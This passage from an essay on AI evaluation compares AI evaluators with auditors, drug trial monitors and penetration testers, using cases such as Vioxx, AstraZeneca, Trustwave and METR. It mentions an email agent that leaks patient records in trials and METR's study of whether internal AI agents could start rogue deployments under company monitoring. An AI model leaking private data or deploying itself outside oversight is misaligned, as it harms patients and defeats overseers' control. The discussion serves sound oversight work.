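An auditor that knows about the theft in March and signs anyway is much more to blame, because it is helping to conceal a crime. The theories of complicity discussed earlier then apply to the fraud as well as to the false opinion.

American law similarly distinguishes making a false statement from assisting someone else's fraud. In 1994 the Supreme Court ruled in *Central Bank of Denver* that investors cannot use the main federal ban on securities fraud to sue someone who merely assisted a fraud. They can sue an auditor for its own false statement if the auditor knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Congress confirmed a year later that the SEC may pursue those who assist, so assisting a fraud is still a federal wrong even though victims cannot sue over it under that ban.

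Suppose an evaluator carelessly overlooks the weakness in the medical email agent, and the developer publishes the evaluator's favorable finding. The evaluator shares the blame for thefts from clinics that connected their patient records because of that finding. It also shares the blame for losses at clinics that never heard of the finding, but only if a competent test would probably have led the developer to repair or delay the agent.

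### What AI evaluators have in December 2026

Auditors can fairly be blamed for signing carelessly, partly because their profession has agreed on what careful work is and partly because refusing to sign has real consequences. AI evaluators have far fewer agreed standards, and their refusal to approve a system has much less effect.

| | Auditors of US listed companies | Evaluators of advanced AI |
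|---|---|---|
| Standards | Detailed rules for both the audit and the accounts | Early and incomplete, often the evaluator's own methods or the developer's own policy |
| Legal mandate | The law requires an audit every year | No general federal requirement in the US; the EU's code of practice calls for outside evaluation of the gravest risks |
| Who needs the signature | The SEC, stock exchanges and many lenders | Usually nobody, unless a customer or insurer asks for it |
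| Reporting serious wrongdoing | Section 10A leads to the SEC | Depends mostly on the contract |
| Leaving the job | The company must file a public notice | Usually no public notice |

Accounting rules specify how a company should report a debt, so an auditor can say that the company broke them. An AI evaluator can report that an agent leaked patient records in 12 of 50 trials, but no generally accepted rule sets how many leaks are too many. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes standards for working with outside assessors as nascent.

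Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the developer only at the highest level, and nobody can yet audit at that level. An evaluator should therefore say plainly how much it has taken on trust. EY was deceived for years even though it belonged to a mature profession and could have asked the banks.

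AI products also change faster than accounts. A financial auditor examines a year that has already ended, but a developer can change a model or its safeguards the day after a test. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, so they want each one to state the conditions under which it holds. A clean opinion on "the model" would be of little use without a version and date.

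The White House Accord gives evaluators a little of the leverage that auditors have, because any of the six companies would be embarrassed to lose its auditor soon after hiring it. But a developer could receive the equivalent of an adverse opinion and still launch without breaking the agreement.

An evaluator can use the auditors' forms of opinion without waiting for a law. For example, after the developer of the email agent added its filter, the evaluator could have written: "The agent leaked patient records in 12 of 50 trials. The developer has since added a filter that we have not tested, so we express no opinion on the version now on sale." A clinic reading this would know to ask for a test of the filter before connecting its records.

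## How drug trial monitors advise stopping a trial they do not control

A drug trial's data monitoring committee is a group of outside experts who periodically review the results and advise the trial's sponsor, usually the company that makes the drug, on whether to continue, but the sponsor decides. Because the committee gives its advice while patients are still taking the drug, its members are closer than financial auditors to the position of an AI evaluator in the week before a launch.

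The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drug trials in the United States, still listed its newest advice on data monitoring committees, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), as a draft in late July 2026. Its 2006 guidance stands until it finalizes the draft. American, European and other regulators also share a guideline on good clinical practice, and they agreed on a new version in January 2025. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes the text as *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026) and has applied most of it since July 2025. The FDA issued it in September 2025 (Galio, *ICH E6(R3) Unpacked*, 2026).

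FDA rules require sponsors to set up a monitoring committee only for certain emergency trials that enroll patients without their consent, though the agency strongly recommends one when patients risk death or serious illness. Merck had no committee for one of its trials of the painkiller Vioxx.

### What the committee sees

In a typical trial, a computer randomly assigns patients to the new drug or a comparison treatment, and the patients, their doctors and the sponsor don't know who is taking which. If the sponsor's staff learned halfway through that the drug was doing badly, they might change who could join the trial or what they measured, and nobody could trust the result.

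The committee sees the results for each group. An independent statistician prepares tables of deaths, side effects and benefits, and presents them only to the members, in a closed session. The sponsor's staff can join an open session about matters such as recruitment and missing data. In the FDA's view, labeling the groups A and B does not make the tables safe to share, because even coded results can be informative.

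Some harms are very hard to detect without comparing patients who got the drug with those who didn't. If a 70-year-old in a trial has a heart attack, a doctor usually can't tell whether the drug caused it, because 70-year-olds have heart attacks anyway. During the trial, the monitoring committee is often the only body that can make the comparison, so if it keeps quiet about an excess of heart attacks, there may be nobody else to warn the patients.

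### What the charter settles in advance

A committee works under a written charter. The FDA wants the members to agree to it before anyone analyzes interim results, and ideally before the first patient joins. The charter states which questions the committee will answer, what it may recommend, when it will meet, what data it will see and who may attend each session. It also covers conflicts of interest and the handling of confidential reports, and it should include the criteria for stopping the trial early.

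The timing matters because people who have seen the results could shape the rules to fit them, perhaps without noticing. For the same reason, the FDA does not want a committee to redesign a trial after seeing each group's results. Under the international guideline, sponsors should also document their agreement with a committee before its work begins, and the committee should document its decisions.

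The sponsor usually helps choose the committee's members, which is a weakness. In its draft, the FDA says members should have no ongoing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors, apart from their pay for committee work. It also says people known to have strong views about the treatment are usually unsuitable. But the FDA warns against defining independence too rigidly, because the researchers who know most about a disease have often worked with the companies that make treatments for it.

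### How the advice reaches the sponsor

After a closed session, the committee sends the sponsor a written recommendation. It is usually as short as "The DMC recommends that the trial continue as designed." Companies sometimes put this in a press release, and investors may take it as good news, though it means only that the committee saw no reason to intervene.

A worried committee can recommend stopping the trial or a milder step, such as lowering the dose, pausing recruitment or excluding high-risk patients. It can also ask the sponsor to tell participants about a new danger and get their consent again. It gives the sponsor only the data needed for the decision, since the trial may continue.

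The sponsor may reject any of the monitors' recommendations. Many cause no dispute. For example, Merck dropped one arm of a skin cancer trial in 2024 after its monitors found that the results met preset criteria for futility, as James (2024) reported in *Merck Discontinues Coformulation Arm of Phase III Trial Evaluating Vibostolimab/Keytruda Combo*. Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document* (2026) recommends that the charter set out what happens if the sponsor disagrees, including how the sponsor records its reasons and when regulators or ethics boards should hear about the disagreement. Advarra sells services to these committees, but the advice is sensible.

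### A stopping rule with five looks

Suppose a company tests a heart drug against a placebo in two groups of equal size. The trial will end after 500 deaths, and the committee will look at the results after every 100. A simple measure of the gap between the groups is:

**z = (deaths on placebo − deaths on the drug) / √(total deaths)**

If the drug does nothing, z will usually be close to zero. When researchers analyze the data only once, at the end of the trial, they conventionally accept a result as significant if z is above 1.96 or below -1.96, which happens by chance in 5% of trials of a useless drug. A committee that checked the data five times using the same threshold would wrongly find an effect in about 14% of such trials, because each check adds another chance of a false positive.

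The statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a solution in 1979. Their rule demands very strong evidence early and nearly ordinary evidence at the end, and it keeps the total risk of a false finding at 5%. For five equally spaced looks, the value needed at look *k* is:

**z = 2.04 × √(5/k)**

| Look | Total deaths | z needed | Two-sided p-value | Deaths that reach it (placebo v. drug) |
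|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4.56 | 0.000005 | 73 v. 27 |
| 2 | 200 | 3.23 | 0.0013 | 123 v. 77 |
| 3 | 300 | 2.63 | 0.008 | 173 v. 127 |
| 4 | 400 | 2.28 | 0.023 | 223 v. 177 |
| 5 | 500 | 2.04 | 0.041 | 273 v. 227 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large at that look if the drug does nothing. In this trial, the gap needed to meet the rule is the same at every look, 46 deaths, which is very large among 100 deaths but modest among 500.

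Suppose the second look shows 118 deaths on placebo and 82 on the drug. Then z is 2.55, which would count as significant in a trial with one look, but the rule requires 3.23, so the committee recommends continuing. At the third look, there are 176 deaths on placebo and 124 on the drug. This gives a z of 3.00, above the 2.63 required, so the committee recommends stopping because the drug works.

Committees usually require less proof of harm than of benefit. The charter for this trial might set the line for harm at a z-score of 2 against the drug at every look. At the first look, 60 deaths on the drug and 40 on placebo would reach that line. A drug with no effect on deaths would reach it by chance in about 1 trial in 15, and the company would have to accept that risk when it signed the charter.

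### Why agreed advice is costly to ignore

Suppose the first look shows 63 deaths on the drug and 37 on placebo, and the committee recommends stopping. If the company had not agreed to a line in advance, it could reply, perhaps sincerely, that 100 deaths is a small number and that early results often reverse. But it did agree to one, when it knew that early results are erratic but not which way these would go. To reject the advice now, it needs a reason it did not have then, such as an error in the data.

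The sponsor may also have to tell the FDA why it is continuing the trial against the committee's advice. The agency can ask for the committee's charter well before the first interim analysis, and its draft guidance recommends that sponsors report every safety recommendation they receive. Existing rules require a sponsor to investigate when a recommendation concerns serious, unexpected harm, and to report the harm if there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused it. The FDA may ask for the committee's records after the trial. If the sponsor continues and more patients die, investigators can compare the charter, the recommendation and the dates, and the sponsor will find it very hard to claim that it did not know about the danger.

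The rule also puts pressure on the committee, because members who recommend continuing after the results cross its threshold will have to explain why. They may have a good reason. For example, if a drug seems to prevent strokes, it may be worth measuring a side effect more precisely before giving up on the drug. Stopping carelessly can also do harm. *ADAPT* (Nissen, 2006) criticized the unusual way researchers ended an Alzheimer's prevention trial early, which left data that nobody could interpret reliably.

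### The VIGOR trial of Vioxx

In 1999 Merck was running a trial called VIGOR, which it hoped would show that Vioxx was easier on the stomach than naproxen, an older painkiller. A letter defending Merck, written in response to *What have we learnt from Vioxx?*, describes the trial's monitoring committee as highly qualified outside rheumatologists and gastroenterologists and a biostatistician. Those specialties suited the benefit Merck was looking for, but the list includes no heart specialist.

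On 18 November 1999, the monitoring committee discussed "excess deaths and cardiovascular adverse experiences" among patients on Vioxx, according to *Most Recent Vioxx Study Shows Merck Will Need More Than Courtroom Theatrics* (2005), which comes from a website for people suing Merck. At its last meeting, in December, the committee decided that the heart problems were not serious enough to stop the trial, but it asked Merck to analyze them as soon as possible. This account comes from an investigation by the US radio network NPR, quoted at length in *Allegations of Conflicts of Interest and the Decision to Continue the VIGOR Trial* (2006).

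Merck wanted to wait, but the chair, Michael Weinblatt, insisted. Merck then proposed to count only the heart problems reported to it by a date one month before the trial ended, and Weinblatt agreed. As a result, Merck left three of the 20 heart attacks in the Vioxx group out of the *New England Journal of Medicine* article on the trial.

The committee later said it had been unable to tell whether Vioxx was harming the heart, naproxen was protecting it, or both. Curt Furberg, a professor at Wake Forest University, objected that there was no good evidence that naproxen protected the heart. He and two other experts told NPR that, in retrospect, the trial should have stopped early. The committee's uncertainty was a fair reason to want more data, but it was not a good reason to keep patients from knowing about the risk. Under either explanation, someone taking Vioxx was more likely to have a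 heart attack than someone taking naproxen, so the committee could have recommended a warning even if it was right to let the trial continue.

Weinblatt's financial ties made the decision harder to defend. He and his wife owned $73,000 of Merck stock when he became chair. Soon after he agreed to the cut-off date, while some patients were still taking the trial drugs, he signed a contract to advise Merck for 12 days over two years at $5,000 a day. He replied that he had always judged independently and that the committee had finished its task. A Merck employee also attended the committee's private deliberations and wrote the minutes, though a lawyer for Merck denied that she had stifled discussion. Even if the members decided honestly, these arrangements left them little means of showing it, though none of this proves that the committee would otherwise have decided differently.

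The monitoring committee's silence outside Merck mattered less after the trial ended. At a hearing printed in the Senate Finance Committee's *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx* (2005), Senator Charles Grassley said that the FDA received the findings in June 2000, including a heart attack rate five times as high on Vioxx, but the drug's label did not change until April 2002. The monitoring committee can hardly share the blame for that delay, because the regulator already had the evidence. It is responsible for its advice during the trial, and Weinblatt for accepting the cut-off. Cut-off dates are ordinary, but readers of the article needed to know about the additional heart attacks, and telling them was mainly up to Merck and the article's other authors.

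In September 2004, another committee had clearer evidence. It was monitoring a trial that compared Vioxx with a placebo, so nobody could argue that the comparison treatment was protecting the heart, which was the doubt that had made the VIGOR committee hesitate. The committee recommended stopping the trial because of a statistically significant rise in cardiovascular harm. Nissen recounts that Merck then withdrew the drug from the market.

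### AstraZeneca's vaccine figures

On 22 March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine had cut symptomatic cases by 79% compared with a placebo in an American trial. BioSpace's *U.S. Officials* reports that the figure came from 32,449 participants and 141 cases. The monitoring committee, which had seen newer data, told the company and two US government agencies late that day that it was concerned about the announcement.

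One of those agencies, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), made the objection public shortly after midnight, according to WKAR's *AstraZeneca COVID-19 Vaccine Trial Data Questioned By Safety Board* (2021). Its carefully worded statement, which appears in Nordic Life Science's *NIAID statement on AZD1222 US Phase III trial data*, said that AstraZeneca "may have included outdated information" and urged the company to work with the committee and publish up-to-date figures quickly.

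*The New York Times* then obtained the committee's letter, which put the vaccine's efficacy at 69% to 74%. ContagionLive's *NIAID, Review Board Challenges New AstraZeneca COVID-19 Vaccine Data* (2021) summarized the letter as accusing the company of deliberately misleading the public, a charge NIAID's statement did not make. AstraZeneca replied, as quoted in HCPLive's *AstraZeneca Responds to Outdated Data Claim* (2021), that its figure came from a planned interim analysis with a cut-off of 17 February, and that its preliminary look at the later data gave consistent results. Within days the company published an updated figure of 76%.

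The first announcement was accurate for its date, and the vaccine worked well by anyone's figures. AstraZeneca's fault was that it left out the less favorable data, much as HireVue left out its auditor's caveats when quoting the audit. AstraZeneca knew that its monitors had seen that data, or could easily have asked them, before it chose which number to publicize.

The committee acted well. Almost nobody else outside the company knew that the figure was out of date, and the committee's silence would have helped the company leave a false impression, even though policing press releases was not its main job. It could also object without publishing confidential data itself, by writing to a government agency that was free to speak. Critics could fairly say that a public quarrel over a few percentage points might put people off a good vaccine, and the committee's own range turned out slightly too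 low. NIAID's cautious wording was still correct after the update, which is a good reason to word dissent so that later data are unlikely to overturn it.

### Where the comparison with AI evaluators fails

The FDA can halt an American drug trial and refuse to approve the drug, so a sponsor that ignores its monitors has to consider how the agency will respond. An American AI developer that ignores an evaluator usually faces no such agency. A regulator can also be slow, as the months that Vioxx spent under its old label show.

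Trial participants agree to take part after learning the risks, and they can leave if they hear of a new one. This gives a committee some justification for waiting for clearer evidence when it sees a worrying trend. An AI evaluator has much less justification for waiting, because the people at risk may not have agreed to take part in a test. For example, patients whose records pass through a clinic's email agent never volunteered to help the developer learn how often the agent leaks records.

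Monitors also have a comparison group and an agreed measure of harm, such as deaths. AI evaluators usually have neither and rely only on results from artificial tests.

Trial committees and AI evaluators also differ in how much they know relative to the organizations they advise. A sponsor that overrules its committee overrules the only people who have seen the results by treatment group. A developer has usually run far more tests on its model than any outsider, so it can tell the evaluator, sometimes correctly, that it has better information. This weakens the evaluator's advice, but it also means an evaluator who stays silent is less often the only one who could have given a warning.

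### What an evaluator could copy now

An evaluator can write a charter without a law requiring one. Before it sees any results, it can agree with the developer on the tests, the possible recommendations and, where the contract allows, the result at which it will advise delay. It can also insist that the developer answer its recommendation in writing. The developer could still launch against that advice, but it would have to reject a standard it had accepted before it knew the results.

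The evaluator can also keep the developer's staff out of its deliberations and write its own minutes. Given what happened in VIGOR, it would be wise for the evaluator to ban its own staff from taking paid work from the developer during the evaluation and for a year or two afterwards. It should include people who know about harms the developer doesn't expect.

AstraZeneca's monitors could also send their concerns to someone outside the company. An evaluator can ask for the same arrangement, in which a named outside recipient, such as a government institute, gets every recommendation at the same time as the developer. This would matter more than most other terms, because the evaluator could then raise concerns without having to choose between staying silent and fighting the developer in public.

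A willing developer could supply a comparison group. It might offer the email agent to clinics that agree to a trial and whose patients have been told, give it to a random half of the clinics first, and let the evaluator count the privacy breaches in each half. If there were 25 breaches in total, a split of 18 to 7 would cross the threshold for harm in the heart drug example. This would work for fairly common faults that clinics can detect, but not for a rare catastrophe, because the evaluator would have nothing to count until the catastrophe happened.

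## How security consultants limit what their tests can be taken to prove

Security consultants look for dangers that may not have hurt anyone yet. In a *penetration test*, a company pays them to try to break into its computer systems before criminals do, and to report how they got in. They cannot make the company repair anything or take a product off the market. But they have developed careful ways of stating what they tested, and AI evaluators can copy this more easily than any other part of their work.

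### How a company commissions a penetration test

A test begins with written authorization from someone entitled to give it, because breaking into a computer without the owner's permission is a crime in most countries. In 2019 Iowa's state court administration hired the security firm Coalfire to test courthouses as well as computers. A county sheriff arrested two Coalfire testers at a courthouse one night because he did not accept that the state could authorize a break-in at a county building. Prosecutors dropped the charges in early 2020.

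The consultant and the client then agree on the *scope*, which lists the systems the testers may and may not attack. Clients often have sensible reasons for exclusions. A hospital may not want anyone experimenting on the system that controls its ventilators, and a company usually can't authorize an attack on a supplier's servers. The two sides also agree on which techniques are forbidden, whom to call if something breaks, and a time limit, often one to three weeks, which criminals don't have.

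In their report, the testers describe each flaw, how serious it is and how to repair it, with enough evidence for the client's engineers to reproduce it. Careful testers also give the dates of the test and list what they did not test. After the repairs, they may *retest* the system by trying the same flaws again. This shows whether the repairs worked, but it does not search the whole system again.

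### Why a clean report proves little

Suppose a company has ten serious flaws scattered at random across its systems. It puts a tenth of those systems in scope, and the testers find 70% of the flaws in whatever they examine. Each flaw then has a 7% chance of appearing in the report. If *s* is the share of systems in scope, *d* the chance of detecting a flaw there and *n* the number of flaws, the chance that the testers report no serious flaw is:

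**(1 − s × d)ⁿ**

The chance that a company with ten serious flaws gets a clean report is 0.93 to the tenth power, or about 48%, even with competent testers who did nothing wrong. Better testers would not help much. If they never missed a flaw in the systems they examined, the company would still get a clean report about 35% of the time. If the company instead put half of its systems in scope, the original testers would give it a clean report only about 1% of the time.

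Because clients choose what a test covers, its results can be a worse guide to their overall security than a test of randomly chosen systems would be. A client may leave out an old system because its staff already know it is in poor shape, and an intruder may need only one flaw in that system to get in.

Customers rarely see the full report, since it could help an intruder. They usually get a short letter from the consultant or a sentence on the client's website. The consultant may have written that it tested the booking site for ten days in March, found no serious flaws and did not test the billing system. The client can shorten this to "independently tested by security experts", which is true, but a customer can't learn from it whether billing details are safe. This is the kind of safety-washing that HireVue's press release made possible.

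### Listing flaws and certifying compliance

When a security consultant reports a flaw, the client's engineers can check the claim. A consultant's list of flaws may be incomplete, but every item on it can still be true and useful. An assessor instead decides whether a company meets a published standard and, if it does, signs a statement saying so. If the assessor overlooks one unmet requirement, the statement is false.

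A client paying for a list of flaws has some reason to want a long one, while a client paying for a certificate wants to pass.

Two common standards show what a certificate covers. Card companies require businesses that handle card numbers to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Companies that store other firms' data often commission a SOC 2 report, which contains an accounting firm's conclusions about their security controls. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) cautions that such a report covers particular controls over a limited period and does not guarantee security.

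### The lawsuits against Trustwave

The American security company Trustwave both looked for flaws and certified compliance, and several of its clients suffered large thefts of card data. The resulting lawsuits show how hard it is to establish, after a theft, what a security company was responsible for.

In late 2013, thieves stole the card details of tens of millions of customers of the retailer Target. Two banks sued Target and Trustwave on 24 March 2014, alleging that Target had hired Trustwave to protect and monitor its systems, and that Trustwave had not kept its promises or met industry standards (Hemenway, *Banks withdraw suit against Trustwave, Target*, 2014). Trustwave's chief executive replied that Target had not outsourced its data security to Trustwave. Both banks dropped the suit about a week after filing (eWeek, *Banks Drop Lawsuit Against Target, Trustwave*, 2014).

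No court examined Trustwave's work for Target, so the banks' withdrawal of their lawsuit is not evidence that the work was good. The banks had made their central claim "upon information and belief", which means they believed it but did not know it first-hand. When the scope of a security company's work is secret, outsiders have to guess at it, and they may blame the company for work it never agreed to do.

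Affinity Gaming, a casino operator, hired Trustwave to investigate a theft of customer data. Affinity later alleged that Trustwave had examined only a small subset of its systems before declaring the breach contained. According to SecurityWeek, Affinity also alleged in its complaint that another security firm, Mandiant, found that intruders had been active before and after that declaration. Trustwave disputed the allegations.

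In September 2016 a federal judge in Nevada let Affinity's contract and fraud claims proceed but dismissed some of its negligence allegations (Trader, 2016, *Trustwave Must Face Casino Co.'s Fraud Claims In Breach Row*). According to a copy of the story on the website of Affinity's lawyers, Stein Mitchell, one fraud claim survived because Trustwave had claimed specialized knowledge, which put it in a position of superiority over its client. The judge was deciding only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim, and nobody seems to have reported a final judgment. If Affinity was right, Trustwave's mistake was to say "contained", a claim about the whole network, after looking at a small part of it.

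The fullest evidence comes from the dispute over Heartland Payment Systems, which processed card payments. Heartland had one network for office work and another for card data. Because the two were supposed to be separate, Trustwave's scans in August and September 2007 left out a payroll application on the office network. In December a hacker used a weakness in that application to plant malicious software. Heartland noticed within two days but failed to remove all of it. Heartland told Trustwave about the weakness but did not fully disclose that someone had already used it.

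Trustwave was then assessing whether Heartland met the card industry's standard. It interviewed 18 employees, reviewed 17 documents and reported in April 2008 that Heartland complied. By mid-May the intruder had reached the card network through connections between the two networks. The intruder then stole more than 88 million card numbers.

Dark Reading's *Insurers Sue Trustwave for $30M Over '08 Heartland Data Breach* reports that Heartland's insurers sued Trustwave for professional malpractice in Illinois in June 2018 to recover the $30 million they had paid out. Trustwave had already asked a Delaware court to declare that it owed nothing, and it called the insurers' demand "time-barred and unwarranted", according to iTnews' *Trustwave sued for $40m over Heartland PCI-DSS checks*.

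In Delaware, the insurers argued that Trustwave should have scanned the payroll application and that Trustwave's own 2008 worksheets mentioned a connection between the networks. Trustwave replied that the industry's rules made the client ultimately responsible for the scope of a scan. It had also warned Heartland in writing that a finding of compliance would not prevent a theft.

The Delaware court dismissed most of the insurers' claims in 2019 because they were filed too late. In March 2024 it ruled that the remaining contract claims needed a trial, and nobody seems to have reported a verdict since. One contract limited Trustwave's liability to the fees it had received, which the insurers put at about $80,000. The judge thought it unclear whether the limit covered these claims. If it did, the judge would enforce it, because selling security services does not automatically make a company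 its client's insurer.

Trustwave also argued that Heartland's failure to clean up its own network had caused the loss. The judge was not persuaded. Heartland needed approval from Trustwave or another recognized assessor to stay in business, so it was unlikely to have ignored Trustwave's advice. An AI evaluator that says the developer would have launched anyway has a better argument, because the developer usually doesn't need the evaluator's approval.

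The certificate did not protect Heartland from Visa either. After the theft, Visa relied on a more thorough forensic investigation to find that Heartland had broken the standard, and it rejected Heartland's argument that Trustwave's report proved otherwise. Heartland settled with Visa for $60 million.

A client also has little legal protection beyond its contract. After thieves stole about two million card numbers from the payment company Euronet, another insurer sued Trustwave. JD Supra's *National Union Fire Insurance Company of Pittsburgh, PA. v. Trustwave Holdings, Inc* explains that Delaware does not recognize an implied warranty that an inspection company's report is accurate, though a client can still sue for breach of contract.

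### Microsoft's government cloud

A more recent case shows that a warning attached to a certificate may have little effect. The US government's FedRAMP program reviews the security of cloud services for federal agencies. For years its reviewers asked Microsoft for evidence of how GCC High, a cloud product for sensitive government work, encrypted data. ProPublica reported in 2026 that Microsoft had not been able to provide the evidence they wanted, and that the reviewers recorded a "lack of confidence in assessing" the product's security. FedRAMP authorized the product anyway. *On Microsoft’s Lousy Cloud Security* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces ProPublica's finding that the authorization came with a kind of "buyer beware" notice to agencies, but still helped Microsoft expand a government business worth billions of dollars.

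Microsoft called the reporting flawed and said that GCC High had gone through a "comprehensive and exhaustive technical review" by agencies, accredited outside assessors and FedRAMP. The reviewers could not tell whether GCC High is secure, which does not show that it is insecure. A financial auditor in that position would normally decline to give an opinion. FedRAMP could have withheld its authorization, which gave its reviewers more leverage than almost any AI evaluator has, but it still authorized the product.

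The company under review hires and pays the outside assessors in this system. In a separate ProPublica investigation into Microsoft's work for the Defense Department, one of these assessors, Kratos, said it determines "if security controls are documented accurately", a narrower question than whether the controls are good enough. A former Microsoft employee who had worked with Kratos compared Microsoft's part in the process to "leading the witness".

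Assessors can also be deceived. In December 2025 a grand jury indicted a former senior manager at a government contractor for allegedly misleading agencies about the security of a cloud platform that the US Army used (U.S. Department of Justice, *Senior Manager for Government Contractor Charged in Cybersecurity Fraud Scheme*, 2025). Prosecutors say the manager ignored warnings from a colleague and an outside firm and hid deficiencies from the assessors (ClearanceJobs, 2025). If the charges are true, the outside firm met its responsibility by giving the warning, and the assessors are to blame only if competent ones would have detected the concealment.

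The accusations against Delve, a startup that automates security compliance, concern certificates issued with almost no checking. DeepDelver (2026), a pseudonymous former client, alleged in *Delve* that the company faked evidence and wrote conclusions for auditors who rubber-stamped them. Delve's founders deny this and say the posts mix fabricated claims with data taken out of context, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). The allegations remain unproven, but accountants have their own concerns about SOC 2 work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes new guidance for accountants who review other firms' work, prompted by the growing volume of SOC 2 reports.

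### Coordinated disclosure

Many people who find security flaws have no client. They study products they have bought or downloaded, so they usually have no confidentiality agreement with the vendor. Most follow some form of *coordinated disclosure*, in which the finder tells the vendor privately, allows a fixed period for repairs, and then publishes. The period is commonly 90 days, the limit adopted in 2014 by Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws in widely used software. Finders often allow much less time if criminals are already using the flaw.

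The deadline puts pressure on the vendor, even though the finder can't stop it from selling the flawed product. If the vendor does nothing, its customers will learn about the flaw and that the vendor had three months to repair it. Because the finder applies the same deadline to everyone, the vendor also can't easily claim that the finder chose the date to embarrass it. Google's Project Zero said in 2020 that vendors were meeting the deadline for more than 95% of the flaws it reported, though they may take a deadline from Google more seriously than one from a lone researcher.

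The main objection is that publication can help attackers. In January 2015, Project Zero published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft was due to fix it. Microsoft had asked it to wait and complained that customers would suffer. Defenders of deadlines reply that criminals may already have found the flaw, in which case secrecy mainly keeps customers from protecting themselves. Although this supports having a deadline, it is a poor reason to refuse two more days. Project Zero soon introduced a grace period of up to 14 days for vendors with a fix on the way.

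Project Zero has since separated its warnings from the technical details. In 2021 it began waiting a further 30 days before publishing the details of flaws that vendors had repaired on time, so that users could install the repair. In 2025 it started a trial in which it announces, about a week after telling a vendor about a flaw, which product is affected and when the deadline expires. An attacker learns very little from this, but customers know that a repair should be coming.

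### Flaws that have no patch

Some faults in AI products can go through the same process. The developer of the clinics' email agent could add its filter, and the evaluator could retest it. A single retest will often show whether a conventional software flaw is still there, but an AI agent may behave differently each time. If the evaluator ran 50 trials and saw no leaks, the true leak rate could still be almost 6%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. The evaluator would need about 300 trials without a leak to bring that limit down to 1%, and those trials would still cover only the kinds of message it thought of.

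A dangerous ability in an AI model is much harder to repair than a software flaw. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, its developer can train it to refuse, filter its answers or restrict who may use it, but the ability may remain available to anyone who gets around these measures. If the developer has let people download the model, it cannot recall the copies. Publishing the finding then does less good than publishing a software flaw, because customers have no repair to install, and malicious people may learn from it which model to try. An evaluator can publish the conclusion and keep the demonstration private, but readers then have to take more on trust.

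The 90-day period also fits AI launches badly. An evaluator that found a fault a week before launch and waited the full 90 days would publish almost three months after customers started using the model. There is less need to publish before launch, since criminals outside the developer can't normally access the model to find the fault themselves. Once the model launches they can, so the launch date is a more sensible deadline for a warning than a fixed number of days.

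An AI evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement, like a hired penetration tester, is less free to publish than an independent researcher. Penetration testers can often justify their silence by pointing out that a break-in would hurt the client, which gives it a reason to fix the flaws. Card companies strengthened that reason by making businesses like Heartland pay for thefts of other people's card numbers. An AI developer may pay for little of the harm its model does to strangers. If so, an evaluator that agrees to keep quiet is relying on the developer's goodwill to fix the fault.

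## Which terms to agree before an evaluation begins

An evaluator has the most freedom before it signs a contract, so people who later judge it will look at what it signed as well as what it did.

METR's 2023 agreements required it to keep its findings secret. When it tested GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI gave it the model's full reasoning and some background information, and METR published its results. It still worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers reviewed the text, according to Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR’s evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*. Outsiders know much more about the 2026 contracts because evaluators have negotiated the right to describe them.

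### When a company can leave without anyone knowing

For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start rogue deployments. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Each also explained how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies decided which of their private information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

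The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, as a courtesy, and METR made minor edits in response. This improved on earlier contracts, which required METR to submit some of its reports for approval.

METR also let any company leave the project silently before the company approved the use of its private information. A company could therefore read METR's private report about itself, dislike it and withdraw. Suppose six companies join such a project and the two with the worst results leave. Readers might take the report on the other four as a fair picture of the industry. There is no evidence that any company left METR's pilot, but a list of four participants doesn't rule out a fifth that withdrew. Readers can check for this if the report states how many companies started and how many finished.

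METR said it had offered the silent exit because its work depends on good relations with companies, and admitted that this dependence had affected smaller decisions too. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting supporting details were removed without telling readers. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to the main question. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

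Evaluators are usually right to leave out weak claims. But if an evaluator is stricter with weak claims that embarrass a company than with those that flatter it, many small and reasonable cuts can add up to a misleading report. An evaluator can guard against this by setting one standard of evidence for both kinds of claim before it starts, and by having someone who doesn't deal with the company apply it. Avoiding comparisons between companies is harder to defend, since an official deciding which company to inspect first needs to know whose monitoring is weakest.

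A reader commented under METR's summary, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That was probably true in early 2026, but it is less true now because six companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors. Evaluators can therefore ask for more than METR did. METR stands by its conclusions but wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose next time.

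### Who controls the published text

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that a METR team had started work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the team's access as "employee-like". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators use Anthropic's equipment and offices, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their conclusions.

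METR published reviews under both the old terms and the new ones within about two weeks, which allows a rare comparison. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the old terms, which let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments. Under the new terms, Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's 5 November assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

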